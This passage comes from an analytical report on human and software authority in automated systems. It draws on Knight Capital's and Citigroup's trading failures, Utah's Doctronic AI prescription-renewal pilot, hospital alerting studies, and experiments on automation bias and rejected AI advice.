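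Part of the difficulty is the number of people involved. The plaintiffs asked for the names of every employee who had a part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. UnitedHealth replied that thousands of employees had, across all the patients the lawsuit might cover. Each of them could truthfully say that the decision was not theirs alone.

Other causes could explain the harm that the patients allege. The plaintiffs claim that the tool had a very high error rate, which would make this a case of a bad model, but no court has tested the claim. The company may also have wanted to pay for less care, and would have found another way to do it without the software. The Minnesota court cited a Senate investigation that reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing fits the plaintiffs'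 account, but the company took on a contractor's staff and methods along with the program, and the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that generally accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its systems made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

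On paper, the chief executive had final authority over Knight's risk controls, and he had to certify every year that they met an SEC rule. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, the certificate he signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Employees below him disagreed about whether some of the written supervisory procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just to confirm that they existed. Knight had no procedure for halting its order router if it malfunctioned, and no guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. When the router did malfunction, the job of stopping it fell to whichever technologists were trying to find the fault.

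The router was meant to split a customer's order into smaller ones, send those to exchanges, and stop when the order was filled. Knight had stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares already traded, and did not check whether Power Peg would still stop once an order was filled. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code that reused the old Power Peg switch, but missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

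At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted. When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders to the exchanges without counting what it had already bought or sold.

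Senior staff saw large positions building up in a holding account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop an order. The main risk screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when volumes were high. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly trace them. The router kept trading while the technologists looked for the problem. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

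By the time the orders stopped, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and was short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading. On 16 October 2013, over fourteen months later, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million.

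The failure at Knight began when a technician missed a server during an installation, not because authority was unclear. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it. An automatic limit would have cut it short without a human decision, and Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. The staff's immediate obstacle was that they did not know what was wrong, and the SEC did not find that anyone had asked to disconnect the router and been refused.

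Knight's technologists needed to know what was wrong before stopping the router only because nobody had given them a rule for stopping it without knowing. If Knight had told them to cut the router off whenever the holding account passed ten times its limit, and to look for the cause afterwards, the confusion about where the positions came from would have mattered much less. Without such a rule, a technician who shut the router off would have been halting a system that carried about one per cent of all US share trading on a guess, and would have had to answer for it if the guess was wrong. The missing authority therefore plausibly accounts for some of the 45 minutes, though nobody can say how many.

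The unread emails are a clearer example of a task assigned to nobody. The system sent them to a group, and no one in the group had the job of reading them.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, both fined the firm. Each published its reasons in a *Final Notice* (2024).

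The order system let traders dismiss "soft" blocks, but no individual trader could override a "hard" one. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether overrides of the soft blocks were appropriate. Once orders were trading, a separate team called the Algorithmic Service Desk monitored them and could release any that the system had suspended. On the morning of the accident, a UK bank holiday, the Service Desk was on leave. By what the FCA calls a "general understanding", its duties passed to the Electronic Execution desk, which normally looked after outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from the bank's own traders.

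The handover took place at 08:48. The trader's usual tool for building such a basket was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value in dollars, then checked one field to confirm the size. A data feed was down, so the system multiplied 58 million units by a default price of minus one and displayed –58,000,000 in that field, the figure the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total.

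At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. The trader could override the soft warnings or cancel everything, and overrode them without scrolling through the list. The soft warning about the basket's total value should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list. It also showed only that the figure could not be found, because the system couldn't calculate the total without market data. A last box displayed about $196 billion for what remained of the basket, and the trader clicked "OK".

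| Control | Who could let the orders through | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings in the pop-up | The trader | Nothing |
| Hard blocks on any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares | No individual trader | 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation box | The trader | Nothing |
| Automatic suspensions once trading began | The monitoring desk | 242 orders worth $163 billion |
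| 284 alerts about very large orders | Information only; the orders went ahead | Nothing |
| Hard block on the value of a whole basket | Absent in London; the New York desk had had one since 2013 | Would have stopped everything |

The trading system rejected another seven orders, worth $7 billion, because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. Altogether, automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. Every control that relied on someone reading a message failed. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the order ended, and an index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes.

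As the market fell, the Electronic Execution desk called the bank's trading desks and checked the newswires to find the cause. Alerts that would have shown it were in the desk's own monitoring system. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's booking, saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and found the mistake. The order took several attempts to cancel and ended at 09:10:30, almost 14 minutes after trading began. A second monitoring team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The regulators published their accounts on 17 May 2024, two years after the event. The two fines totalled about £61.6 million, and the bank also had a trading loss of $48 million.

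Most of this has little to do with authority. The trader was entitled to place the order but typed it into the wrong box, the pop-up was badly designed, a data feed was down, and London lacked a limit that New York had used for nine years. The warnings had also become less effective before that day. After a smaller accident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had told the bank that traders often got the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. People who repeatedly see a warning for trivial reasons will learn to click through it, whatever their formal responsibilities.

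Authority matters more for the minutes after 08:56. The desk that had taken over the monitoring had a different main job, which it was doing that morning as clients asked about a falling market. It may have thought the alerts about internal orders were someone else's responsibility, or it may have been too busy to look at them. The regulators found that the desk failed to escalate the alerts, but did not establish which was the reason.

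Other episodes in the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice are better examples of unclear authority, though they did much less damage. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of automated price quotes, including 31 increases. A written rule required an internal risk council to approve each change, but the traders did not know this and did not ask for approval. The bank's own document on the problem described only possible losses.

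In the accident of November 2020, authority shifted without anyone telling the trading desk. A software update that the bank meant to apply only to clients' orders also imposed price limits on baskets the bank was trading for itself. The trader found out when an order took unusually long to fill, and the bank suffered a minor loss.

In May 2021 a bug caused Citigroup to send an exchange around 600 orders a second for a single client's instruction. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT support team asked the Electronic Execution desk for approval before cancelling the order, and finished by 14:45, after more than a million orders had been sent. The bank's own monitors received no alert because the bug had also disabled the control that would have sent one. Each minute spent waiting for approval would have added about 36,000 orders. It is unknown how much of the 18 minutes was spent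 getting approval, but the case shows why the person who can stop a system may need the authority to do so without asking first.

### From conventional automation to AI agents

Knight's router and Citigroup's trading system were conventional automation. They followed programmers' fixed rules and did not plan or interpret instructions. The sepsis alerts could not treat patients, and UnitedHealth says nH Predict only informs people. None of these cases shows an AI agent acting on a patient's care or moving money under disputed authority, so they support conclusions about agents only by analogy.

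The analogy is fairly good for the part of each failure that concerns people. An agent that can file orders or place trades also has standing access to act, and it can act faster than staff can consult each other. Staff need to know who reads the warnings, who covers for an absent colleague and who may shut the agent off before anyone understands the fault. A firm that had not settled those questions for a router would have the same trouble with an agent.

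In some respects agents could be harder to stop in time. Knight could have caught its fault through a simple comparison of the orders that left the router with those that entered it. No such comparison can show whether a dose suits a patient, so staff might argue for longer about whether anything was wrong. But an agent that pauses to escalate, as Safin and Balta propose, might handle a missing price better than Citigroup's software did. When the order system in London could not value the basket, it showed a warning that the trader could dismiss.

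Matthias's responsibility gap depends on machines that learn. The trading cases involved ordinary software, and no one doubted which firm was responsible, yet the authorities still took more than a year to give a public account. A long wait for an answer is therefore poor evidence that nobody can fairly be held responsible. Regulators penalised the firms and put most of the fault on missing controls, whereas Elish's moral crumple zone would predict that the technician and the trader would take most of the blame. The regulators' decisions do not show what the firms did to those two employees or what colleagues said about them.

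Case reports like these are good evidence that such failures can happen, but very poor evidence of how often they do. Beebe's case shows how an override rule can make a nurse act against her own judgment, and Knight's shows how people can watch a system lose money without a rule for switching it off. *The Wall Street Journal* does not report on a nurse who disagrees with an alert and gets a doctor's approval in thirty seconds, and regulators do not issue notices about traders who dismiss a pop-up correctly. Journalists look for conflict, plaintiffs' lawyers for harm, and regulators for breaches of the rules they enforce, so regulators' reports unsurprisingly describe many missing controls.

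Hindsight also makes Knight's 97 emails look like an obvious warning. Judging the people who ignored them would require knowing how many similar emails arrived on mornings when nothing was wrong. The same is true of Citigroup's pop-ups and the sepsis alerts. Estimating how often unclear authority causes harm would require a record of all the alerts and orders in a period, including those that caused no trouble, and of who could have stopped each one.

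## Studies of systems in use: Utah's prescription pilot and automatic hospital alerts

In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic start renewing prescriptions with an AI agent. Doctronic must tell the state every month how many renewals the agent accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed with it. These counts therefore include cases where nothing went wrong, unlike the evidence from the failures at Knight and Citigroup.

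The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract that the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months and covers 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic's AI agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

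A patient first proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent then checks Surescripts, a database of prescription records, for more recent prescriptions. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the patient may be having a complication from the drug.

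The contract hands authority to the agent in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Who sends the renewal to the pharmacy | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | The agent, once a Utah-licensed physician has approved it | Every renewal, beforehand |
| Two | The next 1,000 | The agent | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | The agent | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

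In Feng and colleagues' terms, the physician is an approver in phase one and an observer in phase two. She still reads every case in phase two, but the patient may already have taken the drug by the time she finds a mistake. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark.

Several people can stop a renewal. A patient can ask for a human physician at any point, a pharmacist can escalate any renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians, and the office can end the pilot at any time. The doctor who wrote the original prescription is not among them. When members of the state's medical board asked about this in March, Zach Boyd, the office's director, said individual physicians could not opt out because the service is sold directly to patients, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI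 prescription program*.

That takes away a control that doctors use. Suppose a doctor gives a diabetic patient only three months of tablets so that he has to come back for an examination when the prescription runs out. The agent might notice that his blood test is overdue and escalate the case, but it would go to a Doctronic physician who has never met him.

### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

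Out of every 100 requests, physicians agreed with the agent's recommendation to renew in about 66 and with its decision to escalate in about 19. They wanted more information about six or seven other patients whose renewals it had recommended, and they thought about nine other escalations were unnecessary.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number matters because a small sample leaves the true rates uncertain. If there were 250 requests, the contract's original limit for phase one, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, and sampling error alone could leave the true rate of agreement anywhere from about 87% to 95%. Even if none of those 180 renewals had seriously harmed anyone, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one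 in 60.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so they could hardly notice a question it had failed to ask. However, they objected to almost one in ten recommendations and almost a third of the escalations, so they were not simply approving everything.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. This could only raise the rate of agreement. The second physician might have questioned some of the renewals that the first accepted, but did not review them.

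The state attributes reviewers' disagreements with the agent to how often physicians disagree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree among themselves. This comparison is sensible because the agent can't agree with both doctors when they disagree. The slides don't give the numbers behind the comparison, but they report that an independent evaluation has begun.

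About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. The office added that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal, these results reflect the agent and a physician working together and provide little evidence of how safe the agent would be in phase two.

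Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because its physicians had found many escalations overcautious. The state's office has said it is in no hurry to make that change. In phase one, a looser setting would mostly save time, since a physician sees every case anyway. In phase two, escalation is the main way a case reaches a physician before the pharmacy gets the order, so a looser setting would take decisions away from physicians without any change to the written phases.

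### Who answers for a bad renewal

Doctronic officials said in January that the company had bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system (Medical Economics, 2026). The contract does not require one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that companies in its program must carry such insurance or insure themselves before they enrol a patient.

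Insurance pays only if somebody is liable, and Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone, according to TechTarget. The contract preserves every legal remedy an injured patient would otherwise have. However, Doctronic's own terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's summary of Mello's article, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Mello still argues in the article that the pilot deserves careful analysis and not "dismissal out of hand", because many patients struggle to get renewals.

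The state later agreed with much of this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written seven weeks after Mello's article, quotes Doctronic's claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Doctronic's terms also limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes any doctor to a malpractice claim. A patient who read both the contract and the terms in April would have had good reason to be confused.

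It is less clear what the physician's name on each prescription means. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes this physician as "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and says licensing standards are unchanged. But under the contract, the licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic physician solely for being the named prescriber, as long as she does not deal directly with the patient or other providers. In phase three, her name could be on thousands of renewals she has never seen.

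The waiver is fair to her, because without it she would likely be in Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions she did not make. But it also means that the bottle carries the name of someone who neither made the decision nor has to answer to the licensing division for it. A patient could still sue her, because the waiver covers only the division's enforcement. The insurance and the revised terms make it more likely that the patient gets paid, but they don't settle who has to explain the mistake.

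### The dispute over who could authorise the pilot

On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Yet in its proposal, which forms part of the contract, Doctronic had promised to share its test results with the state medical board.

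The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also said the board should have drafted its letter in a public meeting. The department separately told KUER that state law did not require it to consult the board.

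The board's best argument is that a renewal is a clinical decision. A patient's kidneys may have got worse, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the old one. A patient who keeps renewing without an assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years. The consumer group Public Citizen made the same case in May in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, told KUER that the pilot had bypassed federal and state safeguards. He wanted the state to suspend and redesign it, partly because he expected it to produce poor data.

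The state's best argument is that the existing ways to get a renewal can be cursory or slow. According to the office's memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, in some cases a 30-day supply, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office also cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. For someone who would otherwise stop taking blood pressure tablets, a careful questionnaire and a quick renewal could be much safer than waiting weeks for an appointment.

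But parts of the same memorandum support the board. The office concedes that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records. It says the drug list excludes anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring, but proposes that patients have current lab results on file before the agent renews certain blood thinners. It attributes its concerns about specific drugs partly to public comments from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The state later removed butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

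The state seems to have the stronger legal case, because the legislature gave the AI office the power to make these agreements together with the licensing division. Boyd was frank about what that power involves in *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, telling Fierce Healthcare that the lines of who does what in medicine are "kind of sacred", and that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". The changes to the drug list suggest that the board had useful medical advice, and that asking for it before launch would have been better than hearing it afterwards.

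This was a dispute between institutions about who could authorise the agent, and there is no evidence that it harmed a patient. Within the pilot, authority over renewals in phase one was fairly clear because a physician decided each one.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

The state has since involved the board more and assigned more tasks to software. On 5 October 2026 it launched three more pilots and announced outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), one company will renew prescriptions, another will draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and a third, Nolla Health, will prescribe for mild to moderate acne.

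Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it writes initial prescriptions. A patient scans their face with an app and fills in a medical history, and the software scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review much like Doctronic's. A physician checks prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients, and checks them weekly after they are issued for the next 400. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Nolla met with the medical board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

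John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own and doubts that they can meet the standards required of humans. Nolla's chief executive replies that acne creams mostly cause redness, dryness or peeling. Both could be right, since Nolla's software has more authority than Doctronic's but can do less harm. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner could kill a patient, whereas the wrong acne cream may cause sore skin.

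The acne pilot also sets a pass mark, which Doctronic's contract does not. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, a company can apply to move to after-the-fact review only if physicians have agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and it has missed no safety exclusions. The office also requires two independent physicians to check each early prescription, whereas HealthDay mentions one. If the same 95% threshold applied to Doctronic, whether its agent could act alone would depend on how the state counted agreement. The agent would fail on the first physician's opinion (91%) but pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%).

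Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. The office has made it harder to move to phase two. Each group of drugs now has to reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office has to approve the move. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires a review of all of them. The office's FAQ lists October 2026 as the end of Doctronic's term and mentions neither an extension nor a move to phase two. Nearly everything known about the pilot therefore comes from phase one, when the agent had the least authority.

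### Hospitals where software calls the team

Some hospitals have given software the narrower power to call a rapid response team, and let it do so straight away. These teams are critical care staff who come to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. Usually a nurse or doctor decides whether to call them. Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied 11 hospital sites where software made the call automatically, so no one on the ward had to agree with the alert first or overcome any reluctance to disturb a senior colleague.

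Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the change, and team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. These patients must have been very sick, since far fewer than a fifth of hospital patients die in general. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change, compared with about 0.76 from the raw figures. Differences between the patients treated before and after the change seem to explain part of the fall. The adjusted ratio implies a drop of about 3.3 percentage points from the original death rate, instead of 4.5.

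That is still a large effect, perhaps too large for the extra calls alone to explain. If both sets of percentages describe the same patients, there were about 12 more calls and at least three fewer deaths for every 100 patients. For the extra calls alone to account for this, more than one in four would have had to save a life. It seems more likely that the team also arrived sooner for patients it would have seen anyway, or that something else about their care improved.

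The software in this arrangement had clear authority, but only to summon people, not to choose a treatment. If the team found a healthy patient, they could leave. A mistaken alert took up the team's time, which could still matter if another patient needed them. An alert like this might have served the patient in Nevada whose nurse refused to give her fluids better, because it would have brought someone entitled to decide.

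### COMPOSER, where a nurse decides

COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction system at UC San Diego Health, monitors patients in the emergency department and alerts the nurse, who decides whether to tell a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) examined 6,217 patients with sepsis seen in two emergency departments before and after the hospital introduced COMPOSER.

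Mortality with COMPOSER was 1.9 percentage points lower than the rate expected without it, which was estimated from the earlier period. This was a relative reduction of 17%, although the data were compatible with a reduction of 0.3 to 3.5 points. Staff also completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments 5 percentage points more often.

Mortality fell by similar proportions in the two studies. In the 11-site study of automatic calls, it fell by about 19% on the raw figures and about 14% after the adjustment, compared with 17% for COMPOSER. The drop in percentage points was larger with automatic calls (4.5 against 1.9), but the patients in that study were already far more likely to die. The comparison is weak because the studies involved different patients, software and emergencies, but it gives no reason to think that taking the decision away from nurses saved more lives than leaving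 it with them.

### What a before-and-after study can't separate

Suppose a patient's blood pressure starts to fall at 2:00 a.m. Under the old system, the nurse notices at 3:00, spends half an hour wondering whether to wake someone, and calls at 3:30. Under the new one, the software calls at 2:10. The patient gets help 80 minutes earlier, 50 because the problem is detected sooner and 30 because nobody has to decide whether they are allowed to call.

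A study that compares deaths before and after the change measures only the total effect. A better alert might have prevented the same deaths without any change in authority. The hospital might also have prevented them without software, by telling its nurses in writing that they could call the team without asking anyone.

Staff attention is a third possible explanation. When a hospital installs a system like this, it usually trains staff to use it, managers track the results, and nurses hear a lot about deteriorating patients for several months. Nurses may then check on patients more often even when the software gives no alert. If so, the benefit could fade once the system is no longer new. The comparison period before COMPOSER was in use also included waves of Covid-19, since it started in January 2021, and these could have made sepsis deaths unusually common. Boussina and colleagues' statistical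 model is meant to account for such changes over time, but it can't rule out all of them.

A trial could separate the explanations by randomly assigning wards to three groups. In the first, an alert would go to a nurse, who would decide whether to call the team. In the second, the same alert would call the team directly. Detection would be equally early in these two groups, so a difference in deaths would have to come from who held the authority. The third group would have no alert, but its nurses would have a written right to call the team, which would show how much the hospital could gain from clear authority alone. All three groups would need similar training, or the effects of attention and authority would again be hard to tell apart.

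### No equivalent from finance

No published study appears to compare losses or wrong decisions at a bank, broker or insurer before and after the firm changed what its software could do without approval. The data probably exist, since trading firms log orders to the fraction of a second and lenders keep records of their decisions. But the firms own those records and have little reason to publish them.

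Citigroup came close to a natural experiment because only its New York desk had the hard limit on whole baskets of trades. Comparing how often each desk sent out mistaken orders, and how large those orders were, would have measured the value of letting software refuse a trade that a person had approved. That comparison would have required data on ordinary mistakes as well as the $444 billion one, but the regulators' notices describe only a handful of ordinary ones.

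## Experiments on when people overrule an AI system

Experimenters know the right answer to each case, which hospital records rarely contain, and can choose when the AI gives a wrong answer. They can then count how often people accept bad advice (harmful deference) and how often they reject good advice (harmful overrides).

### Physicians who received deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six short written cases and could choose to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers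 planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians given flawed advice also listed the right diagnosis first in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

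These averages cover all six vignettes. If the planted errors did no harm in the three vignettes without them, the adjusted gap in the other three was about 28 points. Even then, the physicians would have put the right diagnosis first in more than half of the cases with wrong advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the average.

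Unclear authority can't explain why the physicians made worse decisions. Each physician was the only decision-maker, had no duty to consult the model, and had recently been trained to doubt it.

The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A physician who ignored ChatGPT might also have scored below 84.9%. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice improved their decisions, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below that baseline.

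A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used much the same format with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

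The physicians' authority was the same in both groups, so the gain came from better information. Planted errors are also a favourable test of a traffic light like this. Other models are unlikely to repeat an error that a researcher inserted, but they might make the same error that ChatGPT made naturally, and the light could then be green.

### Experience and deference

In the best-known earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each scan. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the supposed system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

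| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Effect size (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.93 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.96 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.97 |

An *r* of 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum, so all three effects are very large. The very experienced radiologists have the highest *r* despite the smallest drop, probably because their scores varied less from person to person. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the AI system did not exist.

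A smaller experiment on brain scans found that false AI annotations swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had so few readers that one unusually stubborn expert could have greatly affected the result.

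*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases, but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that gain. A hospital that gives its most junior doctor the final say at night is therefore relying on the person whom the AI is most likely to help or mislead.

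### Correct advice that people reject

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system without planting any errors in its answers. The system, CORA, searches medical texts in several steps and answers with citations. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because every doctor answered first without CORA and then with it, part of the improvement could have come from thinking about the questions again.

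The doctors made 736 decisions. In 219 of them, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Chanda and colleagues published counts that can be used to compare what would have happened in those cases under different rules.

| Rule for settling the disagreement | Right answers out of 219 |
|---|---|
| The doctor always keeps her own answer | 48 |
| The doctor chooses each time, as happened | 141 |
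| CORA's answer always wins | 171 |

The doctors wrongly kept their own answer 61 times and wrongly gave it up 17 times. They made each mistake in about 36% of the cases where it was possible, but had more chances to make the first because CORA was right more often than they were. Over all 736 decisions, CORA alone would have scored about 87.5%, roughly five points more than the doctors scored with the final say.

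Citations strongly influenced the doctors' decisions. When CORA was right, they adopted its advice 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a doctor can check the evidence conscientiously and still give up a correct answer.

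People outside medicine reject good advice too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI's advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. The researchers tried breaking the advice down by type of data, adding explanations, and doing both. With both, participants responded appropriately to the advice in 66.9% of trials, up from 61.8%. They improved because they agreed with the AI more often, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. If the four groups were about equal in size, the advice was right roughly 75% of the time, and participants would on average have done better by accepting all of it.

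*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that plays devil's advocate by arguing against the user. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice, whether the AI performed well or badly.

According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* goes further, claiming that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI together, and that physicians overseeing AI might make care worse. CORA's results fit that claim, but multiple-choice questions suit the software because somebody has already examined the patient and written down what matters. A human's final say is most useful when the human knows something the AI doesn't, and a vignette gives both the same information. The nurse in Nevada who refused to give intravenous fluids had seen a dialysis catheter that the sepsis alert had apparently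 not taken into account.

### Who answers first

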